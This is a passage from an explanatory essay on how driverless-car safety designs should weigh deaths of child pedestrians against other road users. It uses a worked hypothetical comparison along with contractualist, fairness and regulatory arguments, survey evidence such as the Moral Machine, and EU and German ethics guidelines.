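Yet few designs are this fixed, as the redesign of passenger airbags showed. Suppose engineers could prevent the 20 additional deaths by making System X drive more slowly near schools, but the extra braking would cause five deaths in rear-end crashes. Total deaths would fall from 500 to 485, so people who judge by the total should also support the change. They would disagree with those defending the children only if the change caused more than 20 deaths elsewhere. Koopman and Widen expect people to object to any recognisable pattern of deaths that a design change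 could prevent at reasonable cost, even while total harm is falling. This objection is to leaving a fault in place, so it doesn't apply if the fault can't be removed.

The choice between System X and System Y is harder because System Y would save 34 more children on foot and 61 more adults outside cars, but 245 more car occupants would die than with System X.

### Killing and failing to save

A company that deploys System X puts people in danger, whereas the drug's owner in Taurek's example fails to save someone but endangers no one. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five. People who hold this view could agree that System X leads to a better outcome than human driving and still deny that anyone may deploy it. *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020) makes the related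 point that minimising harm is not always right when one party has chosen an activity that foreseeably endangers others and had reasonable alternatives.

The philosopher Patrick Lin raised a similar worry about driverless cars in general. If they halved American road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000 a year, they might do so by saving 20,000 people but being involved in the deaths of 4,000 others who would have lived. Lin found this troubling. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote him and take the worry seriously, because they believe a liberal state must not violate one person's right to life to benefit others, however many.

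But a regulator who keeps human driving also authorises something that will kill people. The state licenses human drivers and builds their roads, and in the running example those drivers kill 40 children on foot. The distinction between killing and letting die matters more for the company, which would kill nobody if it stayed out of the market.

Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that moral principles that truly avoid adding up harms and benefits work only in a few unusual cases. If they applied to all the ordinary, lawful conduct that puts others at some risk, they would forbid everything, even driving an ambulance to a patient, because it might hit someone on the way. Anyone who objects to System X because it endangers children therefore can't rely on a ban on putting people at risk, and has to say which risks are acceptable.

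### Prospects beforehand or victims afterwards

Contractualists give some of the most detailed answers. They follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that an action is right if it is justifiable to each person affected. People can object to a policy only on their own behalf, so a thousand small complaints do not add up to a large one. When the outcome is uncertain, contractualists disagree about whose complaints to compare. Johann Frick distinguishes between judging a policy by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) and by who suffers harm afterwards (*ex post*). Rüger illustrates this with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless officials choose one of three vaccines.

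| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% risk of death and otherwise recovers fully, so about 1,000 die | A 0.1% risk of death | A death |
| 3 | 1,000 children, known in advance, die and the rest recover fully | Certain death | A death |

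If the vaccines are judged by what happens to their victims, Vaccine 2 is as bad as Vaccine 3, and both are worse than Vaccine 1. Frick thinks this is wrong about Vaccine 2. If full health is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, then Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Officials who chose Vaccine 2 could honestly tell each family afterwards that they had done what was best for its child, but officials who chose Vaccine 3 couldn't say that to the 1,000 families whose children it was certain to fail.

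Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin use the same idea to answer Lin. Telling a friend to fly rather than take a more dangerous boat is good advice even if the plane crashes. A glued-in windscreen may delay a rescue and lead to someone's death, but fitting it was still in that person's interest. Driverless cars are likewise acceptable to each person if they lower everyone's risk, even though some of the people they kill would otherwise have lived. This also explains why System Y seems less troubling than System X. Both would change who dies, but System Y would also reduce the risk in every role. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin add that it could be a major ethical problem if driverless cars raised the risk for an identifiable group.

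Rüger objects that judging a choice by each person's prospects makes too much depend on what the person deciding happens to know. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and an onlooker must choose whether the villain kills the hostage in the weakest box or injures the other 25. An injury would reduce the value of a hostage's life from 10 to 9.5. If the onlooker can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, a contractualist must spare her, because no one else stands to lose nearly as much. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest one. Each hostage's life then has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain kills and 9.52 if he injures. The killing is now in everyone's interest beforehand, although the only difference is that the onlooker can't see who is in the weakest box.

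A company could exploit this by never investigating which children its cars endangered and then saying that, as far as it knew, every child's prospects had improved. Frick's view offers some protection, since he excuses ignorance only when finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably expect the decision-maker to spend.

Sometimes one group gets all the benefits and another bears only the risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. In the example, ten million people live under flight paths but cannot use planes, and each has a one in a million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten of them will be injured. A contractualist who judges by what happens to the victims has to ban air travel, because losing an arm is worse than any passenger's loss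 of a trip. One who judges by each person's prospects allows it, because a one in a million risk is a weaker complaint than giving up flying. Judging by prospects therefore does not automatically rule out a policy that raises one group's risk.

System X differs from air travel because people will die whether or not it is adopted. If it is, some child will die who would have lived under human driving. If it isn't, some car occupant will die whom it would have saved. If complaints are judged by what happens to the victims, the strongest on each side are equal, and contractualists need a way to break the tie. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break it, which would favour System X.

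### Roles and persons

Car occupant and child on foot are roles, and the same child may be in both on the same day. Under System X, 20 more children die on foot than under human driving, but 35 fewer die in cars, so total child deaths fall from 90 to 75. If the country has a million children, a child who walks and rides as much as the average faces a risk of dying on foot that is 20 in a million higher under System X, but her overall risk of death falls from 90 to 75 in a million. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument would justify the system to her parents.

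System X lowers the average child's risk from riding by 35 in a million and raises the risk from walking by 20 in a million. That net reduction wouldn't justify the system to the parents of a child who seldom rides. If risk is proportional to exposure, a child who walks as much as the average but rides less than four-sevenths (57%) as much is worse off under System X, because her risk from riding falls by less than 20 in a million. For example, if a quarter of children ride a fifth as much as the average and all children walk equally, the risk to each child in that quarter rises by 13 in a million (20 from walking minus 7 from riding).

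| Risk of death per million children | Human driving | System X |
|---|---|---|
| Children who seldom ride (250,000) | 50 | 63 |
| All other children (750,000) | 103 | 79 |
| **All children** | **90** | **75** |

Deaths would rise by about three among children who seldom ride in cars and fall by about 18 among other children. The real difference would probably be larger, since children who seldom ride are likely to walk more. Crash records give a victim's age and role but not how often she rode in cars, so the official categories would not show the added deaths in the first group.

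Wealth inequality could make the division worse. Berkey notes that richer people already get more of the benefits of driving while poorer people bear much of the risk, and he expects autonomous vehicles to begin as a luxury. Children whose families have no car and can't afford driverless taxis would face the added danger as pedestrians and get little of the added safety that passengers have.

Views that agree about System Y differ about these children. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would see a major problem, because the children form an identifiable group whose risk has risen. Morgan-Knapp argues in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* that regulators should permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if no one can expect to be worse off because of it, so on his view the 63 in a million would be enough to reject System X. Frick's approach points towards accepting System X. The children who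 seldom ride can complain of a rise of 13 in a million, but if the regulator kept human driving, the other children could complain of missing a fall of 24 in a million.

Compensation might make the loss easier to accept. Endörfer thinks people like Jeb are owed payment for the harm they actually suffer, and that judging by prospects can't explain why, since it supports only a payment reduced to match the probability of harm. If a child's death called for $10 million, her family would receive $130 for a rise in risk of 13 in a million. Endörfer calls this result callous. But even the full payment would go to the parents and do nothing for the child who died.

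A defender of System X could also argue that children may benefit from it later in life. Someone who seldom rides in a car at eight may drive every day at thirty, when System X would protect her well. Even a person who never rode in a car would be slightly less likely to die on the road over a lifetime, because total deaths outside cars fall from 300 to 290. But more of those who die would be children. If a child loses 70 years of life on average and an adult 35, the 20 additional child deaths take away 1,400 years, while the 30 adults saved gain only 1,050. A lifelong pedestrian could therefore expect to lose more years of life despite the lower risk of death. The calculation also assumes that System X would stay unchanged for a lifetime, which is unlikely.

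### Ten thousand schoolchildren

In a more extreme case from Koopman, which he stresses is hypothetical, every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run red lights. Koopman expects headlines about lawbreaking robotaxis and dead schoolchildren to overshadow those about the 30,000 lives saved, "and for good reason". His prediction about the headlines is plausible, but it doesn't show that the public would be right to react that way.

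Counting people instead of roles helped the case for System X, but it does not help here, because the average child would be in far more danger overall. Koopman's 10,000 is about 58 times the number of American children who died as pedestrians in 2024 and nearly ten times the number who died on the roads in any role.

The case may seem so bad because the victims are children, because the cars break the law, or because the harm falls entirely on one group. Changing one of these features at a time helps to separate their effects.

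Suppose first that the victims were pedestrians of all ages. Pedestrian deaths would rise by 41%, from 7,080 to 10,000, which would still be objectionable, though probably less shocking. But this version changes the proportional increase as well as the victims' ages, because so few children die on foot now. A fairer test would use a group of adults with similarly few deaths, such as roadworkers. Killing 10,000 of them a year would also seem intolerable, which suggests that the victims' youth is only part of the explanation.

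Suppose instead that the cars stop at red lights and drive within the limit, but 10,000 children a year still die because they run out from behind parked vehicles too late for the cars to stop. The company may be less to blame, but the danger to each child is the same. Koopman and Widen describe a nearly opposite case, in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90% and all the remaining ones happen because automated vehicles roll through stop signs. Based on the 2024 total, that would leave about 700 deaths. Every pedestrian could be much safer than now, so no group need have become less safe to make another safer. People would still be right to demand that the company fix the fault.

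Finally, suppose the vehicles still ran red lights, but the 10,000 deaths were spread across all road users in today's proportions. Only about 44 of the victims would be children on foot, and every group would be about 75% safer. The law-breaking would still be a reason for anger, but no group would be trading its safety for another's. Another of Koopman's cases involves such a trade, with no law-breaking and victims of all ages. Affluent people ride in robotaxis with no risk of death, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths of 2022 gives about 22,600 a year, which is little more than half of today's total for all road users, but the pedestrians still have a serious complaint.

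People made less safe by driverless cars object that their own risk has risen, whatever their share of the deaths. If driverless cars killed only 100 people a year, all of them children on foot, the harm would be as concentrated as in Koopman's school zones, but fewer children would die on foot than in 2024, when 172 did.

Koopman's case also challenges the argument that children grow up. A baby born into his imagined country would have a quarter of today's lifetime risk of dying on the road. Even if each child killed lost twice as many years as the average victim does now, the baby's expected loss in years of life would be half what it is today. Anyone who defends System X by appealing to whole lifetimes must therefore either accept the 10,000 deaths on school crossings or explain why greater safety later in life doesn't justify a nearly tenfold risk in childhood.

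## Whether pedestrians and children have a stronger claim to protection

Hardly anyone would give a child pedestrian's death the 26-fold weight needed to cancel System X's advantage over human driving. But there are good arguments for protecting pedestrians, especially children, somewhat more than if every death counted equally. Even a small extra weight could change how closely a car passes a cyclist or how fast it drives past a school.

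### Riders choose the car and benefit from it

The people inside a driverless car chose to use it and get a journey in return. A pedestrian whom it passes did neither. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that riders should therefore bear more of the risk. He imagines Jerry, whose well-maintained self-driving car suffers a freak fault and leaves the road. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or steer into a ravine with Jerry inside, and either carries a high risk of death. The argument for the ravine runs roughly as follows:

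1. Jerry chose to use a machine that he should have known might endanger someone, and he could have avoided using it at reasonable cost.
2. A person who makes such a choice is liable to some of the harm if the danger arises.
3. Janey made no such choice, since sunbathing in a park creates no danger on the road.
4. A third party who can direct the danger at either of them must direct it at the liable one, unless something more important is at stake.
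5. The car's programmer is such a third party.

A person can be liable without being to blame. Jerry did nothing wrong, but his choice is why somebody now has to face the danger, and it seems unfair for that to be Janey. Because Jerry was careful, he is only slightly liable, and ideally the two would share the risk. Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a four in five chance of endangering Jerry and one in five of endangering Janey. If Jerry were driving, he might be allowed to save himself, because people are seldom morally required to give up their lives. A programmer doesn't have that excuse, because the programmer's own life is not at stake.

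This rule takes priority over minimising harm, so following it can lead to more deaths. Suppose driving into the ravine would kill Jerry 30% of the time and a collision would kill Janey 20% of the time. In a hundred such emergencies, always choosing the ravine would lead to 30 deaths instead of 20.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that the user of a car that crashes acted no differently from other users and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability. A more serious problem is that the first step compares using the car with not travelling by car at all. Someone who takes a driverless taxi instead of driving may be reducing the danger to pedestrians, and it seems odd to hold that choice against her.

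Berkey reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to fairness. He argues that cars should distribute the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone who might be hurt, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. One such reason is that an unequal distribution would reduce total harm. Another is that pedestrians endanger nobody and cyclists endanger others only slightly, so people in vehicles should perhaps bear more of the risk. He suggests that it may be wrong to program a car to swerve into one pedestrian even if that is the only way to save several occupants.

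Those two exceptions conflict over System X. It kills 150 fewer people than System Y, which counts in its favour, but it does so by increasing the risk to children who endanger nobody. Berkey generally prioritises reducing total harm and only briefly explains why pedestrians might be owed more protection, so his principle doesn't settle the choice.

Most people are both riders and pedestrians, but the arguments from benefit and consent treat them as separate groups. These arguments therefore apply best to people who walk a lot and ride little, such as the children in the earlier example who seldom ride, or people in the roughly 8% of American households without a car. Giving extra weight to everyone on foot is a crude way to help them, because it also protects frequent riders whenever they walk.

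Riders might also refuse a car that protects them less. Krügel describes online surveys from 2016 in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but were much less willing to buy one. Suppose one design would prevent 500 deaths if everybody used it, and another, which protects pedestrians better but riders less, would prevent 520. If the benefit is proportional to the number of users, the second design would lose its advantage if it attracted about 4% fewer users than the first.

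Berkey agrees that society should accept an unequal gain in safety if the only alternative were no gain at all. He doubts that this is the real choice, because companies could explain to buyers that even an impartial car is much safer than driving. He worries more about competition. Once one company sells cars that always put their occupants first, rivals that hold back may lose customers and would protect hardly anyone. He therefore thinks every company has a duty not to be the first to sell such cars.

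The added risk to riders may also be small. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, a car programmed to consider everyone's risk raised its own risk by less than 9%. If the risk of death rose by the same proportion, a car that would otherwise halve its riders' risk would still cut it by about 45%. Passengers in a driverless taxi also don't choose its settings, whereas the buyer of a private car might want to.

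### People who already face the most danger

On Goodall's figures, a mile on foot is more than 50 times as dangerous as a mile in a car, partly because walking a mile takes much longer. At a walking speed of 3 mph, an hour on foot is nearly six times as dangerous as an hour in a car. The risk also differs by race. In 2022 Matthew Raifman and Ernani Choma estimated that Black Americans die at more than twice the rate of white Americans per mile walked and more than four times the rate per mile cycled.

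Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, explains that these inequalities are one reason the European Commission's expert group wanted driverless cars to reduce differences in vulnerability. But vulnerability can mean either that a collision harms a person more or that the person is already in more danger than others.

Software that minimises expected harm already accounts for the greater damage a collision does to people outside the car. If a collision at some speed is ten times as likely to kill a cyclist as a driver, the cyclist's expected harm is ten times as large, and the car will leave her more room even though its software gives both lives equal weight. Giving her extra weight because she is fragile would count her fragility twice.

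Pedestrians may also have a stronger claim because they already face more danger than drivers. On what Parfit called the priority view, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Cutting a pedestrian's risk by one in a million would then matter more than cutting a driver's by the same amount.

Motorcyclists face even more danger than pedestrians, but few people think that cars should therefore favour them over pedestrians. This is probably because riding a motorcycle is usually a choice, whereas many people walk because they have to. If so, existing danger matters most when the person could not easily avoid it, so this argument relies on the earlier one about choice.

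Protecting whoever is most fragile can also be unfair. Goodall describes a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. To minimise harm, it would hit the one with the helmet, who would suffer for having taken a precaution. He also cites evidence that a 70-year-old is about three times as likely as a 20-year-old to die in a crash. Protecting the most fragile would therefore favour older people, whereas most arguments about age favour the young.

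### Whether a child's death counts for more

A child who dies usually loses more years of life than an adult. If a child loses 70 years on average and an adult 35, as in the earlier example, 38,150 years of life are lost under human driving, 24,798 under System Y and 20,125 under System X. Measured this way, System X reduces the loss by 47% instead of 50% and still does better than System Y. Counting years gives a child's death twice the weight of an adult's, far less than 26 times.

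The "fair innings" argument, which the philosopher John Harris set out in *The Value of Life* (1985), is based on how long people have already lived. On this view, everyone deserves the chance to live a reasonable span, perhaps 70 years, and anyone who dies sooner misses out on something older people have enjoyed. In this form, the argument favours a child of eight over a man of 80 but not over a woman of 40, because neither the child nor the woman has reached the threshold. The health economist Alan Williams later proposed a graded version that gives more weight to people likely to fall further short of a normal healthy life. That would favour the child over both adults.

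The main objection, also from Harris, is that each person who wants to go on living stands to lose the rest of their life, whether five years or fifty, and may value it just as much. Many people believe that the state should protect its citizens equally, and Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected choosing victims by age. The graded version also gives a 20-year-old a stronger claim than a 30-year-old, although few people would want a car to distinguish between them.

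American agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death so that they can compare the cost of safety rules with the deaths the rules prevent. This value, called the value of a statistical life, is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $94 to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $9.4 million to prevent one expected death. That was the Department of Transportation's figure in 2015, and by 2023 it had risen to $13.2 million. The department uses the same value for people of every age.

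Attempts to vary the value by age have met resistance. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency abandoned an alternative calculation that valued the deaths of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults, after critics called it a "senior death discount". The same year, the White House told agencies to value risks to children at least as highly as equal risks to adults unless they had compelling evidence against doing so. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's death at twice an adult's.

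Studies of what people would pay give some support to valuing a child's life more highly than an adult's. James Hammitt and Kevin Haninger (2010) asked Americans how much they would spend to avoid fatal illness from pesticides on food. The answers implied a value of $6 million to $10 million for an adult's life and $12 million to $15 million for a child's. But Robin Jenkins and colleagues (2001) found that spending on bicycle helmets implied a lower value for children than for adults. Their evidence is weaker, because a helmet's price shows only the least that its buyer was willing to pay. In any case, parents' spending on their own children mostly reflects love and the family budget, so it doesn't show that other people's children have a stronger claim on a driving system than adults do.

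A better argument for protecting children is that young children are bad at judging traffic. When Elizabeth O'Neal, Jodie Plumert and colleagues (2018) at the University of Iowa had people cross a busy road in virtual reality, cars hit six-year-olds on 8% of crossings and twelve-year-olds on 2%, but never hit anyone aged 14 or over. If a child at the kerb is several times as likely as an adult to step out at the wrong moment, slowing down for the child prevents several times as many deaths, which is a good reason to do it even if every life counts equally.

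### Pedestrians who break the rules

Kauppinen's argument about responsibility can also count against pedestrians. In a case he calls Reckless, three friends racing home jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver is too close to brake and can either hit them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not steer towards Sven, even though staying on course puts three people at risk instead of one, because the friends created the danger and Sven did not.

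Kauppinen then replaces the friends with three marathon runners who follow a misleading sign and jump over a barrier into traffic, believing that the road is closed. They cause the danger just as the friends did, but they could not have known it, so their claim is as strong as that of a man on the footpath, and the driver should endanger him instead of the three. Kauppinen holds people responsible for a dangerous situation only if they could have known that they might create it, had a reasonable alternative and acted voluntarily. The friends would also keep their full claim if they were running from a terrorist attack.

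Breaking a traffic rule is a poor guide to responsibility. Someone who crosses against the signal after checking an empty road may be taking more care than someone who steps onto a crosswalk while looking at a phone. A person who crosses in the middle of a block may have no safe crossing nearby. Young children often fail the first of Kauppinen's conditions because they can't judge the danger they are creating. German law similarly does not hold children under ten liable for accidents with motor vehicles unless they acted deliberately. Responsibility therefore gives little reason to discount the deaths of the 20 additional children killed under System X, at least if most of them are young.

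People already have a strong reason to avoid being run over, which weakens the argument that holding pedestrians responsible encourages them to take care. It may be fair to let reckless adults bear a danger that would otherwise fall on a bystander, but that doesn't justify a car giving them less room when nobody else is at risk.

Kauppinen doubts that cars will soon be able to tell recklessness from an innocent mistake. As one compromise, he suggests that people take over the driving where collisions with pedestrians are likely and such judgements matter. He was writing when driving systems still had trouble with red lights and stop signs. Since then, Waymo's cars have had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the company's benchmark predicts for human drivers. To make up for that difference, human drivers would have to be far better than the cars at deciding whom to endanger in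 an emergency, and few drivers have time to make that decision.

### What people say they want

The largest study of public opinion on these choices used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide who should die when a driverless car's brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 scenarios with two possible outcomes. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' number and ages, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

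Age had one of the strongest effects. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, which is equivalent to saving the young about three times out of four. They also had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) found a similar preference for the young when people steered a car in virtual reality. The study also included kneeling adults, to check whether participants were responding to height rather than age.

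The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group made up largely of Latin American ones. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries:

| Country | Sparing the young | Sparing more people |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.00 |
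| China | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. Japan's zero therefore means that visitors from Japan cared less about numbers than those from any other ranked country, not that they were indifferent to them.

The visitors were volunteers, so they don't represent their countries, and they had no way to say on the site that age shouldn't matter. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested the effect of that restriction on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose between two groups, and their answers closely matched those on the website. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most of them did, for age as well as for sex and social status. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose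 equal treatment did so. In a second study, 53.1% still wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it, so there is considerable support for the idea that rule-breakers have a weaker claim.

Most everyday driving decisions slightly raise or lower the chance of a crash. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how cars should distribute such risks. In a similar, earlier German survey, each of 1,807 participants saw a driverless car between two other road users and could move it towards either. Driving in the middle made a collision least likely, but any collision would kill everyone involved.

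Suppose an empty driverless car is travelling between a car carrying five people and a car carrying one. If it stays in the middle, it has a one in a million chance of hitting each, so the expected deaths are six per million trips. Moving towards the car with one occupant might change the chances to 0.7 and 1.6 in a million. Collisions would rise from 2 to 2.3 per million trips, but expected deaths would fall to 5.1 (5 × 0.7 + 1.6). Participants in the German survey tended to make this trade, and did so about as much when they imagined themselves inside the driverless car.

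The eight-country study found much the same. Most people in every country weighed the severity of a crash as well as its probability, and countries differed little. The surveys about certain death had found people reluctant to accept risk for others' sake, but this study found no such reluctance. People in every country gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability justified. This is evidence against a widespread belief that people outside cars have a special claim to protection, at least for cyclists. The published results don't compare road users by age, so they provide no evidence about children.

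People's answers to dilemmas in which someone is certain to die may not apply to small risks. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the Moral Machine's creators acknowledged that its cars identified every character and predicted every death with complete certainty. A real car might mistake a short adult for a child, and it can usually slow down instead of hitting one person to spare another. People may also be willing to accept a tiny extra risk to protect a stranger's child, but not certain death. Goodall points out that nobody uses the value of a statistical life to decide whether to rescue trapped miners, and he suggests that the value of preventing a death should rise steeply as the death becomes more certain.

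Even a clear and stable majority wouldn't show that children have a stronger claim. Visitors to the Moral Machine also preferred, though less strongly, to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. If popularity justified favouring the young, it would justify favouring executives too. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) accepts such results as a summary of a culture's preferences but denies that they show what is ethical. *Machine Ethics* compares following such preferences to teaching schoolchildren to imitate the majority.

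Public opinion still matters, since people should have some say in the risks that others impose on them. But *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that building majority views into cars could lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. Most adults in a car-dependent country travel much further by car than on foot, and they could vote for cars that move risk onto people who mostly walk. Young children would have no vote, and the German survey included only people aged 18 to 69.

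## Rules for combining gains and losses

Someone who thinks that children on foot have a stronger claim to protection still has to decide whether that claim is strong enough to justify rejecting System X. Philosophers, engineers and campaigners have proposed several rules for such decisions, and these rules lead to different conclusions in the running example.

| Rule | What it requires | System X | System Y |
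|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | The fewest deaths | First, with 500 | Second, with 650 |
| Weighted total | The lowest sum after some deaths count extra | First at small weights | First at larger weights |
| No category worse off | No increase over human driving in any category | Fails | Passes |
| High average plus a floor | Ten times safer overall, and never worse in any driving conditions | Fails, at 2 times safer | Fails, at 1.5 times safer |
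| Separate conditions | A lower total, no risk transfer onto vulnerable groups, and several others | Fails | Passes those that death counts can test |

### The lowest total

The utilitarian rule is to count every death equally and choose the option with the fewest. Under this rule, System X ranks first, System Y second and human driving, with 1,000 deaths, last. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle and build it into their planner, but they add other principles because overall risk can be low while one road user's risk is exceptionally high.

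Positive risk balance is a weaker rule of the same kind, because it sets a minimum standard without ranking the systems that meet it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted it in 2017. Koopman and Widen quote the commission's second rule, under which licensing is unjustifiable unless a system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Under the third rule, technologically unavoidable risks are acceptable as long as the balance is positive. Systems X and Y both meet the standard, so this rule alone would give a regulator no reason to prefer either.

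Some definitions set a stricter comparison. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver as the benchmark, which removes the advantage a new car has over an old one. Engineers also use a rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this rule takes its standard from comparable systems already in service, so the order in which systems arrive matters. System X could join System Y on the roads, because its total of 500 is below System Y's 650, but System Y would fail if System X were there first, even though every group is safer with System Y than with human drivers.

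All these rules can hide a large increase in a small category. System X kills 440 people other than child pedestrians. It would keep a positive risk balance even if it also killed 559 child pedestrians, almost 14 times as many as human drivers do. Its total would still be lower than System Y's if it killed 209 child pedestrians. Official rules that take human driving as the baseline have the same gap. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds it unclear how developers working under the UN and EU regulations should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

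### Weighted totals

A weighted total keeps the addition but lets some deaths count for more, for any of the reasons in the previous section. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposal to value a child's death at twice an adult's is a rule of this kind. With a weight of *w* for each death of a child on foot and one for every other death, as in the earlier comparison of System X with human driving, Systems X and Y are equal when

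440 + 60*w* = 624 + 26*w*, so 34*w* = 184 and *w* = 5.4

System Y is better than System X when *w* is above 5.4, because choosing it saves 34 children on foot but leads to 184 more deaths among other people, or 5.4 for each child saved. Human driving ranks above System X only when *w* is above 26, so between those two weights System Y ranks first, System X second and human driving third.

The thresholds change if the extra weight goes to a different group.

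| Deaths with weight *w* | Human driving | System X | System Y | Y beats X | Human driving beats X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children on foot | 960 + 40*w* | 440 + 60*w* | 624 + 26*w* | Above 5.4 | Above 26 |
| All children | 910 + 90*w* | 425 + 75*w* | 591.5 + 58.5*w* | Above 10.1 | Never |
| Everyone outside cars | 700 + 300*w* | 210 + 290*w* | 455 + 195*w* | Above 2.6 | Never |

When the weight applies to all child deaths, System X does better than human driving at every weight, because it lowers both child deaths and other deaths. The threshold for preferring System Y also rises, to about 10, because System X protects children in cars better than System Y does and the weight now covers those children. The threshold is lowest when the weight applies to all deaths outside cars. If a death outside a car counts twice as much as one inside, System X still has the lower weighted total,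 790 to 845. If it counts three times as much, System Y has the lower total, 1,040 to 1,080.

Modest weights can also combine. Suppose a regulator doubles the weight of any death outside a car, because the victim didn't choose the risk, and also doubles the weight of any child's death. A child on foot then counts four times, an adult on foot or a child in a car twice, and an adult in a car once. System X scores 925 and System Y 929.5, so a slightly larger weight for either reason would put System Y ahead. The figure of 26 therefore makes System X's lead look more secure than it is. Someone would need an extreme weight to prefer human driving to System X, but people with fairly ordinary views about children and pedestrians could prefer System Y.

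Using weights is difficult because somebody has to publish them. A regulator that set *w* at 6 would have to tell the families of car occupants that it had been willing to let up to six occupants die to save one child pedestrian.

### No category worse off

The best-known rule against trading one group's safety for another's comes from *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by 14 experts appointed by the European Commission. Santoni de Sio, the group's rapporteur, points out that the experts spoke for themselves, not for the Commission.

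Their first recommendation sets a "minimal requirement" that automated vehicles do not increase physical harm overall, compared with an appropriate benchmark based on conventional driving. It adds a "further requirement", which they base on justice, that no category of road user should be at more risk of harm from automated vehicles than under the same benchmark. Both requirements cover injuries as well as deaths and allow no margin for small increases. Cleaner air or lighter traffic cannot make up for added harm. Each new model or software update has to comply by itself, so a manufacturer cannot average a bad update with earlier good ones.

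The recommendation is looser in other respects. It is advice, and the short version at the front of the report leaves out the requirement about categories. The baseline is human driving, so an update that raised System Y's deaths among children on foot from 26 to 39 would still pass, although the experts also want safety to keep improving. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, thought the experts should have taken a firmer position on the baseline. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), it called for automated vehicles to be at least as good as the safest drivers.

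The experts also leave the list of categories open. Their examples are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers, and they don't mention age. If children on foot are a category, System X fails because their deaths rise from 40 to 60, while System Y passes. If all pedestrians are one category, the result depends on how many of the 260 adults killed outside cars were walking. Suppose half were, roughly the proportion on American roads, and that System X reduces adult deaths by the same percentage among walkers, cyclists and motorcyclists. Pedestrian deaths of all ages would rise from 170 to 175, and System X would fail. If three-quarters were walking, pedestrian deaths would fall from 235 to 232.5, and System X would pass, although 60 children on foot would still die.

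Recommendation 5 goes further and allows designers to correct existing inequalities. For example, they may give cyclists more room if cyclists' share of deaths is larger than their share of the time people spend on the road. Other groups may gain less safety as a result, as long as none suffers more harm than it does now. A designer could adjust System Y so that it kills 10 fewer children on foot and 20 more car occupants. Total deaths would rise from 650 to 660, but deaths in every category would remain below their level under human driving.

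A regulator that used only shares of deaths to find inequalities would wrongly conclude that System X had harmed adults outside cars, because they make up a larger share of deaths under it even though fewer of them die. A regulator applying Recommendation 5 therefore needs death rates as well as shares.

Under Recommendation 6, a car's behaviour in a dilemma, where it must hit someone, may be acceptable if it follows from the principles that govern how it distributes risk in ordinary driving. The experts propose no separate rule about victims for these emergencies.

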